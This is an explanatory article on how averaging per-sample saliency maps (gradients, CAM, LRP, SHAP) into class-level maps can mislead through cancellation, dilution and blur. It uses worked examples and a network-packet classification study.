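# Averaged saliency maps and interference between modes: why they become hard to read and what can be done

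## Saliency maps and how they are combined into one map per class

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output of a machine-learning model. The parts may be pixels in a photograph, columns in a table of measurements, or bytes in a network packet. For photographs, researchers usually draw the scores as a heatmap over the picture. The terms attribution map, sensitivity map and feature attribution mean much the same thing. Researchers mostly use saliency maps to study neural networks, whose calculations are too long to follow by eye. Each map covers only one input, so to describe how a model recognises a whole class, researchers often average the maps of many inputs from that class. The average is easy to compute, but it can be hard to read and can show a pattern that appears in no single input.

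A simple spam filter might add 2 points each time the word "free" occurs in an email, subtract 3 for each "meeting", and add half a point for each exclamation mark. An email with four uses of "free", one "meeting" and two exclamation marks then scores 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. The saliency map of this email is (8, −3, 1). "Free" raised the score most, "meeting" lowered it, and the exclamation marks had little effect. Each number is the impact of one feature in one sample, so the same filter can produce a different map for another email.

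Samek, Montavon and colleagues give a real example of about the same size in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020). A small neural network predicted that a particular concrete mix would be weak. The map attributed this to the small amount of cement and the below-average age, partly offset by a large amount of blast furnace slag. A network has no single column of weights that contains these numbers, so people have invented many ways to calculate them.

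### Four ways of computing the scores

A gradient map shows how fast the class score changes when one pixel changes a little. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) approximates the network near a given image $I$ by a linear function, $S_c(I) \approx w^{T}I + b$, where $S_c$ is the score for class $c$. The vector $w$ holds the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, and one backward pass through the network computes all of it. For the spam filter the gradient is (2, −3, 0.5) whatever the email, so "meeting" ranks above "free" even in an email that uses "free" four times, because the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives back the contributions (8, −3, 1), at least for a linear model. Simonyan and colleagues also took the absolute value of the gradient, so their maps have no sign.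 The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) defines gradient saliency in both a signed and an absolute form.

Class activation maps (CAMs) come from image networks of a particular build. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces a stack of feature maps, each a coarse grid that marks where some visual pattern occurs. The network sums each grid into one number, multiplies that number by a weight for the class, and adds up the products. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, applied the weights before summing over positions:

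$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^c \, f_k(x,y)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at position $(x,y)$, and $w_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$. The order of summation doesn't affect the total, so the values of $M_c$ over all positions add up to the class score (Zhou and colleagues set the bias term to zero). The map $M_c$ is small, 14 × 14 in one of their networks, and they enlarge it to the size of the image.

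The weights can be negative, so an original CAM can have negative values. Grad-CAM, a popular successor, takes its weights from gradients, so it works with more kinds of network. It also sets every negative value to zero and then scales the map to between 0 and 1, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* explains. Both steps do little harm to the map of a single sample, but they do considerably more harm to an average of maps.

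Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output score and splits it among the neurons of the layer below, in proportion to what each one supplied. It then repeats the split, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. In the basic rule that Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, derived, neuron $i$ receives

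$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} \, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its connection to neuron $j$ one layer up. Nothing gets lost on the way down, so the scores of all input features sum to the output $f(x)$. A positive score is evidence for the class and a negative score is evidence against it. The rule becomes unstable when a denominator is close to zero, and practitioners use several modified versions.

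Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. With features as the players, the calculation adds features to the model one at a time, notes how much the prediction changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages that change over every possible order of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

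$F$ is the set of all features, and $S$ runs over the subsets of $F$ that don't contain $i$. The number of subsets doubles with each extra feature, so when there are many features people use approximations, such as those in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). In that paper's version, called SHAP, an absent feature is one whose value is not given to the model. The scores sum to the output minus the average prediction, which is called the base value.

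That choice of base changes the map. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to the weight times the feature's difference from its average. Suppose the average email contains one "free", one "meeting" and two exclamation marks. The map of the example email becomes (6, 0, 0), with a zero for "meeting" because the email contains the word once, just like the average email. These scores are also signed, but they measure each feature's contribution relative to the average email.

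Signs matter for averaging because only signed scores can cancel. LRP, Shapley values and original CAMs keep the sign, gradients keep it unless one takes the absolute value, and Grad-CAM discards negative values. The methods also often disagree strongly with one another. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An average over samples should therefore use one method with fixed settings. Otherwise, differences between methods will be mistaken for differences between samples.

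### From one sample to a class

A saliency map of one sample is a local explanation, while a description of how the model treats a class or a whole dataset is a global one. People want global explanations largely because they don't have time to inspect thousands of heatmaps. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) gives the example of watermarks that appeared in about 20% of the horse photographs in a well-known training set, and that models had learned to use as a shortcut. Someone who opens five of those photographs at random has roughly a one in three chance of seeing no watermark. Class-level maps also let an expert compare classes and check whether the model relies on features that ought to matter.

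There are global explanations that involve no averaging. Simonyan and colleagues, for instance, also generated artificial images that drive a class score as high as possible. Such an image may be informative about the class, but it gives no account of what the model did with the actual samples. An aggregated map starts from those samples. With $N$ maps of the same class, and $a_i^{(n)}$ for the impact of feature $i$ in sample $n$, it is

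$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} a_i^{(n)}$$

computed separately for every feature.

The advantage of taking the mean is that if the scores in each map sum to the model's output for that sample, the scores in the aggregated map sum to the average output for the class. Samek and colleagues use the same property when they pool scores over groups of samples and groups of features, because the pooled totals still account for the whole prediction. An aggregated LRP map is therefore an exact breakdown of the average output for the class, but it can still describe the individual samples poorly.

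Unsigned maps lose this property. When signed maps are combined, the result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) uses both versions. Averaging first gives less weight to features whose sign varies from sample to sample. Taking absolute values first highlights the most active features, regardless of sign.

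*Towards the Visualization of Aggregated Class Activation Maps* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2023), the study of network traffic that described interference between modes, arranges the maps as a table with one row per sample and one column per feature. The aggregated map averages each column into a single number. The column contains the feature's impact distribution, meaning the spread of its impact over all samples of the class. This distribution may have one peak, with most samples near the mean, or two, for example one near 0.9 for packets in which a certain byte determined the classification and one near zero for packets in which it had no effect. With two peaks, the mean falls between them, where there may be hardly any samples.

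Each such peak is a mode. "Mode" can also mean a group of samples whose maps resemble one another and differ from those of other groups. The peaks in a column usually correspond to these groups, but not always, since different columns may split the samples differently. Statisticians call a distribution with several peaks multimodal. This sense is unrelated to "multimodal" models, which take both images and text.

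### The same position has to mean the same thing

Averaging feature by feature assumes that feature 10 represents the same kind of thing in every sample. When this is true, the samples share coordinates. Examples include a table of concrete mixes, where the age column always contains an age, and packet headers, where the protocol defines what each byte contains. Cherepanov and colleagues call such data "semantically structured" and limit their method to it.

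The same pixel can show different things in different photographs. A dog may sit on the left of one picture and on the right of another, so pixel (50, 80) can be an ear in the first and lawn in the second. The watermarks and other shortcuts that Hinns and Martens discuss also move from image to image. A pixel-by-pixel mean of the saliency maps therefore spreads a small, sharp pattern over all the places where it occurred, even if the model used it in the same way every time.

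Some inputs are only partly aligned. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) uses photographs of barley kernels from a machine that cuts out, rotates and centres each kernel. This roughly aligns the kernels, although no two have quite the same shape. Network packets can lose their alignment partway through. A UDP header is 8 bytes long and a TCP header at least 20, so unless somebody pads the shorter one, the content after the header starts at different positions in different packets. It therefore helps to check how far into the input the shared layout extends, as well as whether one exists.

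### One scale for all maps

The other preparation concerns the strength of the maps. CAM software normally stretches each map between its own lowest and highest values, so even a faint map fills the whole colour range. This is convenient for looking at one image, but it distorts an average because it removes the differences in strength between maps.

Suppose one packet has impacts of 8 and 2 at two bytes, and another has 0.2 and 0.8 at the same bytes. The plain means are 4.1 and 1.4, so the first byte matters about three times as much as the second. Dividing each map by its own maximum gives (1, 0.25) and (0.25, 1). Both means are then 0.625, so the two bytes appear equally important. Averaging the divided maps is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the originals in which the maps with the smallest maxima get the largest weights.

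*Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (Li, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual scaling can mislead even before maps are averaged. For a model that told cats from dogs with about 99% accuracy, the map for the class "dog" was brighter for a picture of a cat than for a correctly classified picture of a dog. To put all maps on a common intensity scale, the paper collects the 10th and 90th percentiles of the map values over a whole dataset, passes every map through the same smooth curve based on those two numbers, and keeps the negative values.

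To test it, they summed the values in each map and, on eight datasets, correlated the totals with the model's raw class scores across images. For Grad-CAM, the correlation rose from 0.75 to 0.995 on cats and dogs, and from 0.53 to 1.00 on breast ultrasound.

These figures are less surprising than they look, because the values of a CAM sum to the class score by construction, so a map that keeps its scale should track the score closely. The low correlations before the change are more useful, because they roughly indicate how much information the usual processing discards. They do not isolate the effect of scaling, since Li and colleagues restored the negative values in the same step. A common scale also does not correct a map that was wrong to begin with. On handwritten digits, Grad-CAM's correlation was −0.68 before the change and −0.81 after it, which Li and colleagues attribute to the way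 Grad-CAM computes its weights.

Tětková and colleagues use a simpler fix. They divide all maps from one method by a single number, either the largest value in the whole set or the 99th percentile, which keeps a few outliers from setting the scale. Dividing by a shared constant preserves the relative strengths of the samples. The raw scores can be averaged without scaling if nobody needs to plot the mean.

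Some analysts rescale each map because they care about its shape, not its strength. Samek and colleagues describe a procedure that normalises maps before sorting them into clusters, which is reasonable for finding samples that the model handled in similar ways. However, the mean of the rescaled maps no longer adds up to the average class score, and a sample with a low class score counts as much as one with a high score.

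## What averaging does when the maps form several groups

Suppose a model recognises one class of network packets from six header fields, and the packets of that class fall into three modes. In mode A, field 1 raises the class score strongly and field 4 lowers it just as strongly. The model relies on field 2 in mode B and on field 3 in mode C. Field 4 raises the score in both. Field 5 raises the score slightly in every packet, and field 6 has no effect. The numbers below are invented.

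| Feature | Mode A (40%) | Mode B (40%) | Mode C (20%) | Mean | Between-mode variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.194 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.194 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.130 |
| 4 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.540 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### The mean is a weighted sum of the mode maps

Let $N_k$ be the number of samples in mode $k$, and $\pi_k = N_k/N$ its share of the class. The mode map $\mu_k$ is the mean of the maps in that mode alone. Sorting the samples by mode before adding them up gives

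$$\bar{a} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \sum_{n \in k} a^{(n)} = \sum_k \frac{N_k}{N}\left(\frac{1}{N_k}\sum_{n \in k} a^{(n)}\right) = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k$$

This only regroups a sum, so it holds for any saliency method and for groups of any shape. For feature 4 it gives 0.4 × (−0.9) + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.

The weights are positive and add up to one, so the mean always lies between the mode maps. With two modes it lies on the straight line that joins them, and with three it lies inside the triangle they form. Averaging can therefore make a feature look too weak, but it never gives a feature a larger impact than it has in its strongest mode.

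But no packet in the example lies near the mean. The closest mode map, B's, is at a distance of 0.90 from the mean (the square root of the summed squared differences), which is as large as the whole impact of a decisive feature.

### Cancellation, dilution and composites

The word "interference" for this kind of distortion comes from Cherepanov and colleagues. Here it means only the addition of signed numbers, in which positive and negative saliency scores from different samples cancel. Unlike interference between waves, it doesn't depend on phase, which is how far one wave lags behind another.

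*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) uses "interference" in the wave sense. It analyses explanations by frequency and warns that adding explanations computed with different settings causes "destructive interference" when their terms are out of phase. This problem comes from the method's settings, so it can occur even if the data has no modes.

Feature 4 has an impact of magnitude 0.6 or 0.9 in every packet of the class, and no other feature is as consistently strong. But the impact is positive in some packets and negative in others, so the values cancel and the mean is zero, the same as for feature 6, which the model does not use.

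The mean of feature 4 is exactly zero only for this mix of packets. It would be 0.15 if mode A made up 30% of the class, and −0.30 if mode A made up 60%. An analyst who collects packets on a different day could therefore find that a feature has changed sign, although the model is the same and only the proportions of the modes have changed.

The same thing happens to other explanations that average over samples. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average prediction changes as one feature varies, and it is itself the average of one curve per sample. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) simulates data from the formula

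$$Y = 3X_1 - 6X_2 + 12X_2\,\mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon$$

where each $X$ varies evenly between −1 and 1, the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when its condition holds and zero otherwise, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. When $X_3$ is negative, the slope of $X_2$ is −6. Otherwise it is +6. A random forest of 500 decision trees, trained on 1,000 observations, learned this well enough for the single curves to rise or fall clearly, but the averaged curve for $X_2$ was almost flat.

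*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses the term "aggregation bias" for a global effect that represents many individual observations badly. In its example, a model of bicycle rentals, the effect of the hour of the day has a different shape on working days than on other days. *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation* (2026) still lists the problem among the known weaknesses of global effect curves. Something similar seems to happen inside language models. In a test on 100 sentences, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that attributions for a single sentence carried information about the direction of an effect, and that averaging removed this information.

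Feature 3 never changes sign, so nothing cancels, but only a fifth of the packets use it. Averaging therefore dilutes its impact from 0.9 in mode C to 0.18, below the 0.3 of feature 5, although feature 3 matters three times as much in that mode. In general, a feature with impact $s$ in a mode of weight $\pi$, and none elsewhere, has a mean impact of $\pi s$. This is below the impact $c$ of a constant feature when $\pi$ is less than $c/s$, which is one third here. Features 1 and 2, at 40%, stay just above that threshold.

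Taking absolute values before averaging doesn't prevent dilution, because the zeros from the other modes still lower the mean.

The mean map is also misleading as a whole. Someone who reads (0.36, 0.36, 0.18, 0, 0.3, 0) as a description of a typical packet would conclude that the model weighs features 1, 2 and 5 about equally and gives feature 3 less weight. No packet fits that description, because the model uses exactly one of features 1, 2 and 3 in each packet and always uses feature 4.

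The impacts in the mean map add up to 1.2, which isn't typical of any mode. They add up to 0.3 in mode A and to 1.8 in modes B and C. The mean map is still an exact breakdown of the average score, so it correctly shows that feature 4 contributes nothing to that average.

### What the variance adds

The spread around the mean preserves some of what the mean loses. For a sample in mode $k$, the deviation from the overall mean has two parts:

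$$a^{(n)} - \bar{a} = \bigl(a^{(n)} - \mu_k\bigr) + \bigl(\mu_k - \bar{a}\bigr)$$

The part in the first bracket is scatter around the sample's own mode map. The part in the second bracket is the same for every sample in the mode. To get the covariance matrix, one multiplies each deviation by itself (as a column times a row) and averages over all samples. The mixed products drop out, because the scatter within a mode averages to zero. What remains is

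$$\Sigma = \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k \Sigma_k}_{\text{within modes}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \pi_k (\mu_k - \bar{a})(\mu_k - \bar{a})^{T}}_{\text{between modes}}$$

where $\Sigma_k$ is the covariance matrix inside mode $k$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the diagonal of the between-mode term gives the last column of the table. For feature 4, for example, it is 0.4 × 0.81 + 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.54.

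Real samples also vary within their modes. If each feature has a standard deviation of 0.1 within every mode, this adds 0.01 to its variance. Feature 4 then has a total variance of 0.55, 98% of which comes from differences between modes. Feature 6 has the same mean, but its variance is only 0.01, all of which comes from variation within modes.

Averaging removes almost three quarters of the maps' squared strength. The squares of the six impacts add up to 1.44 on average in the mode maps, but only 0.38 in the mean map. The difference, 1.06, is exactly the sum of the between-mode variances.

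The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ show how pairs of features vary together. With the scatter included, features 1 and 4 have a correlation of −0.97, because feature 4 counts against the class in the packets where the model relies on feature 1. Features 1 and 2 have a correlation of −0.63, and an analyst could guess from this that the model tends to use one or the other. The mean map doesn't show this pattern, since it gives both features a value of 0.36.

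However, the variance is an imperfect warning. A variance of 0.55 could also come from a single wide peak centred on zero, and computing the split requires first assigning each sample to a mode. Rare modes are also easy to miss. A feature with an impact of 0.9 in 1% of the packets has a mean of 0.009, and the mode adds 0.008 to its variance, less than the ordinary scatter does. Neither number would attract attention, although the model may be relying on a shortcut in those packets.

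### More samples, and when the mean is the right summary

Collecting more packets doesn't help, because it brings the computed mean closer to the true mean of the class, which is already a mixture of the groups.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, work out how many maps an average needs. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent values that stay within a fixed range. To keep the error of one feature's mean below $t$, except with probability $\delta$, it is enough to average

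$$m = \frac{(z_u - z_l)^2}{2t^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

maps, where $z_l$ and $z_u$ are the lowest and highest impacts the feature can have. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many maps.

Feature 4 in the example ranges from −0.9 to 0.6 if one ignores the scatter. With $t = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives 1,660 maps. After averaging that many, an analyst can be at least 95% sure that the average lies within 0.05 of the true mean. Because the true mean is zero, the larger sample strengthens the wrong impression that the feature doesn't matter.

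Binder and colleagues intended the average for a different use, where it is sensible. They consider many altered copies of one input, such as a tissue image with varied colours or a photograph with added random noise. They exclude geometric changes, so every object stays in place. If the model treats all the copies in much the same way, their maps consist of one pattern plus scatter. The between-mode term is then zero, the mean is the pattern, and each additional copy removes more of the scatter. They also prove that, for a version of LRP that passes on only positive contributions, an impact can span a range of at most 1 when the output to be divided is set to 1, however large the network's weights are. The formula then requires only 738 maps for the same precision.

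A class can behave this way too. In the simulation with the flat curve for $X_2$, the curves for $X_1$ all rose with only small variations, so averaging them lost little. Two modes also do no harm when they are close together compared with the scatter within each. Two equally large, normally distributed groups with the same standard deviation form a single peak until their means are more than two standard deviations apart. Up to that point, the overall mean lies where samples are common.

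### Blur: one pattern in different places

So far each feature has had a fixed meaning. We can also calculate the exact damage from patterns that change position between images, like the watermarks in the horse photographs.

Let $p(x)$ be the pattern that the model's attention to, say, a watermark leaves in a one-dimensional map, and let $s$ be the distance by which the pattern has moved in a given sample. That sample's map is $p(x - s)$. If a share $\rho(s)$ of the samples has shift $s$, the mean is

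$$\bar{a}(x) = \sum_s \rho(s)\,p(x - s) = (\rho * p)(x)$$

The star stands for convolution, the operation image software uses to blur a picture. Averaging shifted maps therefore blurs the pattern, and the distribution of the shifts determines the shape of the blur.

Take the pattern (0.3, 0.9, 0.3), and let a third of the samples have it one position to the left, a third in the middle and a third one position to the right:

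| Position | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted left | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Not shifted | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Shifted right | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Averaging lowers the peak from 0.9 to 0.5 and widens the pattern from three positions to five, while the total stays at 1.5. For a pattern without negative values, the variance of the mean map is the variance of the pattern's positions, weighted by impact, plus the variance of the shifts. Here that is 0.40 + 0.67 = 1.07.

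In two dimensions the loss is larger. A spot of 10 × 10 pixels that can appear anywhere in a region of 100 × 100 pixels covers one hundredth of that region, so averaging spreads it into a haze at about one hundredth of its strength. When a pattern is this small compared with the range of its shifts, the mean map looks like $\rho$ rather than $p$. It shows where the objects tend to be in the photographs and hardly anything of what influenced the model's output.

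If a pattern is far to the left in half the samples and far to the right in the other half, the mean contains two separate copies at half strength, which a reader might mistake for two features that occur together. A shifted pattern can also cancel itself if it has both positive and negative values. For example, averaging (−0.9, 0.9, 0) with the same pattern one position to the right, (0, −0.9, 0.9), gives (−0.45, 0, 0.45). The middle position is zero in the mean even though it mattered in both samples.

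Averaging recordings of the brain's electrical response to a repeated stimulus blurs the response when its delay varies. In *Measuring Latency Variations in Evoked Potential Components Using a Simple Autocorrelation Technique*, Campbell and Leandri (2021) simulated 30 identical pulses, each 40 milliseconds wide, and shifted each at random by up to 20 milliseconds either way. The average had a lower and broader peak than any of the pulses.

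They then added recorded brain noise about as strong as the pulses and measured how well pairs of single recordings correlated within short time windows. The median correlation at the peak was above 0.8 without shifts but indistinguishable from zero with shifts of up to 10 milliseconds, although the average still had a visible peak. A peak in an average is therefore poor evidence that the individual samples peak in the same place.

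Blur can also look like a difference in strength. In *Spontaneous Fluctuations in Sensory Processing Predict Within-Subject Reaction Time Variability*, an early peak in the averaged brain response was 36% smaller in the third of trials with the slowest reactions than in the third with the fastest. In a simulation that gave every trial's peak the same height and reproduced only the scatter in timing, the averaged peak was still 33% smaller. Most of the apparent weakness could therefore have come from the averaging. *Assessing the influence of latency variability on EEG classifiers* also notes that two averages may differ in height because the responses differ in strength, timing, or both.

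The same caution should apply when comparing the averaged saliency maps of two classes. If cats sit in the middle of most pictures and birds appear all over the frame, the average map for birds will be fainter even when the model responds to each bird as strongly as to each cat.

The mean alone is not enough to undo the blur, because a sharp pattern that moves and a broad pattern that stays put can have the same mean. Knowing the likely form of the pattern helps. For sharp edges whose positions follow a bell curve, *Quantifying the Resolution of a Template after Image Registration* (2024) estimates the standard deviation of the shifts by finding the amount of smoothing that matches the scatter.

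*Multireference Alignment is Easier with an Aperiodic Translation Distribution* (2017) gives a more general result by also using the second moments, which are the averages of the products of the values at each pair of positions. Together, the mean and second moments determine the pattern and the distribution of the shifts, up to one overall shift. The proof requires that the distribution of the shifts is not periodic and that the pattern contains every frequency. It also assumes a single pattern, which a class with several modes doesn't have. When the shift of each sample can be estimated, aligning the samples before averaging is simpler. In *Additive Noise, Shift Recovery, and Signed Signals in the Cumulative Distribution Transform* (2026), this gave a much sharper result than averaging directly.

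### Averaging over trained networks

Some researchers average maps for a different purpose, keeping the input fixed and varying the network. Training starts from random weights and presents the data in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. These networks may be equally accurate and still have different saliency maps for the same photograph.

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of an image network called ResNet18 on ten classes of photographs. All of them reached an accuracy of between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, they computed the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the 30 maps at every pixel, and from these a signal-to-noise ratio:

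$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. For plain gradients the ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than what they had in common. SHAP was worse, at 0.39, and Grad-CAM applied to the last layers was best, at 2.36. In some hand-picked examples, such as a picture of a golf ball, the area highlighted in a single network's map barely overlapped the area highlighted in the mean.

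The proposed remedy is to average the maps, which divides the noise by the square root of the number of networks. With 30 networks, the signal-to-noise ratio improves about 5.5 times, to more than 3 for plain gradients. Every network receives the same photograph, so pixel (50, 80) corresponds to the same part of the image in every map, and averaging doesn't blur objects by misaligning them. The mean is the right summary if the networks differ only by random scatter around a shared pattern.

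But scatter and modes can produce the same ratio. Without the scatter within modes, the six-feature example has no noise, yet the same formula gives it a ratio of 0.62 / 1.03 = 0.60, almost the value that Woerl and colleagues measured for gradients. They also observed that the norm of the mean drops as more networks are averaged, and took this as a sign of uncorrelated noise. In the example, the norm drops from between 1.1 and 1.3 for a single map to 0.62 for the mean because of cancellation and dilution.

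This average would mix modes if, say, half of the networks recognised a dog by its ears and the other half by its coat. When Woerl and colleagues looked through the maps one after another, the variation seemed to come partly from networks "focusing on different features" of the class, along with background noise. They didn't test whether the networks fell into groups.

Bykov, Höhne and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of maps in *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks*. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set, so one can draw many networks from it. They approximated this by switching off random parts of a small trained network, computed absolute gradient maps for one picture of a pair of trousers, and clustered the maps. The mean maps of the seven resulting clusters highlighted visibly different parts of the picture. Clustering methods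 tend to return groups whether or not the data have clear gaps, so the number seven means little, but an overall mean would hide the differences between the cluster means. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) shows that the predictions of such networks can also form several peaks.

There is still a good argument for using the mean. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so if a system's output is the average output of many networks, the mean of their gradient maps is the system's gradient map. Bykov and colleagues prove that this also holds for integrated gradients (a method that adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input) and for the basic LRP rule in networks with ReLU activations. The equality fails if you take absolute values, so it doesn't apply to the trouser maps.

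Whether a composite map is useful also depends on its purpose. Woerl and colleagues use the network only as a tool for learning about the data, for instance which features of a tissue image go with a better prognosis. For that purpose, a composite of ears and coat may even be an advantage, because it includes more of the features that can identify a dog. But it would poorly describe how any one of the 30 networks works, so an auditor who has to approve one of them needs that network's own maps.

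How much the networks' maps differ depends on what varied between the training runs. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained 100 networks per setting on five datasets. They varied the initial weights, the order of the data and which units were randomly switched off during training, first separately and then together. For pairs of similarly accurate networks that put the same input in the same class, they counted how many of the most relevant features the two maps shared. On the three tabular datasets, varying the initial weights generally led to the least overlap. The source of randomness made less difference on the two image datasets, but the image networks also had a different architecture, so the type of data may not be the reason. Low overlap between pairs doesn't show that the networks form distinct groups.

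Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of spread with every aggregated map, either the standard deviation across networks or how often each feature ranks among the top few. The same advice applies to averages over samples. In the six-feature example, feature 4 has one of the two highest impacts in 60% of the packets, more often than any other feature, even though its mean impact is zero.

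## The network-traffic study that described interference between modes

Cherepanov and colleagues named interference between modes in a study of internet traffic, which they presented in July 2023 at a conference on explainable AI in Lisbon. They work with neural networks that predict from a single packet which application sent it, for example Skype, Netflix or the old chat program ICQ. Network operators use such predictions to manage bandwidth and look for suspicious traffic, but may not trust a prediction that nobody can explain.

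Cherepanov, Ulmer and colleagues (2022), in *Visualization of Class Activation Maps to Explain AI Classification of Network Packet Captures*, built a tool that displays the saliency map of one packet at a time. They also averaged 100 maps for each application and listed the bytes that stood out, but gave no measure of spread. The same group's 2023 study adds one, along with a way to split an average when the packets' maps differ.

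### The packets and the network

The packets come from ISCX VPN-nonVPN, a widely used public dataset whose creators ran common applications and recorded the traffic, both directly and through a virtual private network. The classes differ greatly in size. FTPS, a file transfer protocol, has about 7.9 million packets, while the chat program AIM has about 5,000. Cherepanov and colleagues therefore drew a random sample of roughly 5,000 packets from each of the larger classes, which keeps about one FTPS packet in 1,600. The FTPS sample would have a slightly less than even chance of including any packet from a group of 1,000 unusual ones, so modes that are rare in the original traffic may be missing from the maps.

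The researchers removed the Ethernet header, which describes the physical connection, and replaced both IP addresses with zeros so that the neural network could not memorise them. They then padded shorter packets with zeros until every sample was 1,500 bytes long, with each byte treated as one feature.

The classifier is a one-dimensional convolutional network whose filters slide along the packet, covering five neighbouring positions at a time. It has six convolutional layers with between 16 and 128 filters each, followed by the pooling step and the single layer of class weights that a class activation map (CAM) requires. On test packets, the network reached an F1 score of 92.8 out of 100, which combines precision (the share of packets assigned to a class that belong there) with recall (the share of packets in a class that the network assigns to it).

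The CAM of a packet has one value per byte, but each value also depends on nearby bytes. A filter in the first layer covers five bytes, and each further layer adds two on each side, so after six layers a value can depend on 25 consecutive bytes. A strong impact at the port numbers may therefore come partly from the fields next to them.

To build the aggregated map of an application, Cherepanov and colleagues averaged, byte by byte, the CAMs of packets that the network had assigned to it. An analyst can also choose the median or the highest density peak. Because the network's own predictions define the classes, an average can include packets that really belong to other applications, and these errors could form a small mode. In 2022 the group had used only packets that the network classified with well over 90% confidence. That excludes many errors, but it may also exclude genuine packets that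 the network handles in an unusual way.

### A coloured square for every byte

Box plots could show the distribution of each byte's impact, but 1,500 of them are too many to compare. A common chart for SHAP values shows each feature's mean absolute impact as a bar, but not how much that impact varies between samples. Cherepanov and colleagues reduce each distribution to two numbers and draw both in one small square. The squares are arranged in byte order, from left to right and row by row.

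The colour of a square shows the aggregated impact, from blue for the lowest values through white to red for the highest. Its size shows variability, which they chose to measure with entropy for this dataset. Squares get smaller as the impact varies more from packet to packet, so a large square means that the packets agree. Even the smallest squares are big enough for their colour to be visible.

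White is ambiguous because it marks both bytes that have no effect in any packet and bytes whose positive and negative impacts cancel. In the example with six header fields, features 4 and 6 both have a mean of zero, so both would be white. They would differ only in size, with a large square for feature 6 and a small one for feature 4. Dilution makes colours paler, so feature 3 would be a pale red.

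All this assumes that white stands for zero. Cherepanov and colleagues mention a scale centred on zero, but they also describe white as the middle of the range between the lowest and highest aggregated values, which may not be zero. In the six-feature example, the means run from 0 to 0.36, so the middle is 0.18. On such a scale, feature 3 would be white, and features 4 and 6 would be the deepest blue, as if they were strong evidence against the class. A colour scale with equal limits on both sides of zero avoids this.

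The study illustrates the display with a usage scenario in which an imagined network expert examines the maps. She starts with the large red squares to check whether the classifier's behavior matches what she knows about packets. The squares that may hide interference are small, and white if the cancellation is complete, so they are the easiest to overlook.

In three of the four applications shown, bytes 10 to 12 stand out. They hold the transport protocol number and the IP header checksum. The expert can verify the protocol quickly, because some applications use TCP and others UDP. The checksum is harder to interpret. It depends on the whole IP header, including the addresses, so it still contains some information about them unless someone recalculates it after setting the addresses to zero.

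The encrypted part of the packets has hardly any impact in any class. Positive and negative values could cancel to give a mean near zero, but a later result makes this unlikely here. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (Cherepanov, Sessler and colleagues, 2026) reports that limiting the input to the informative part of the payload did not worsen classification. A retrained network can sometimes make up for missing bytes by using others, but well-encrypted bytes look like random noise, so there should have been little to learn from them.

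### Splitting the average with a histogram

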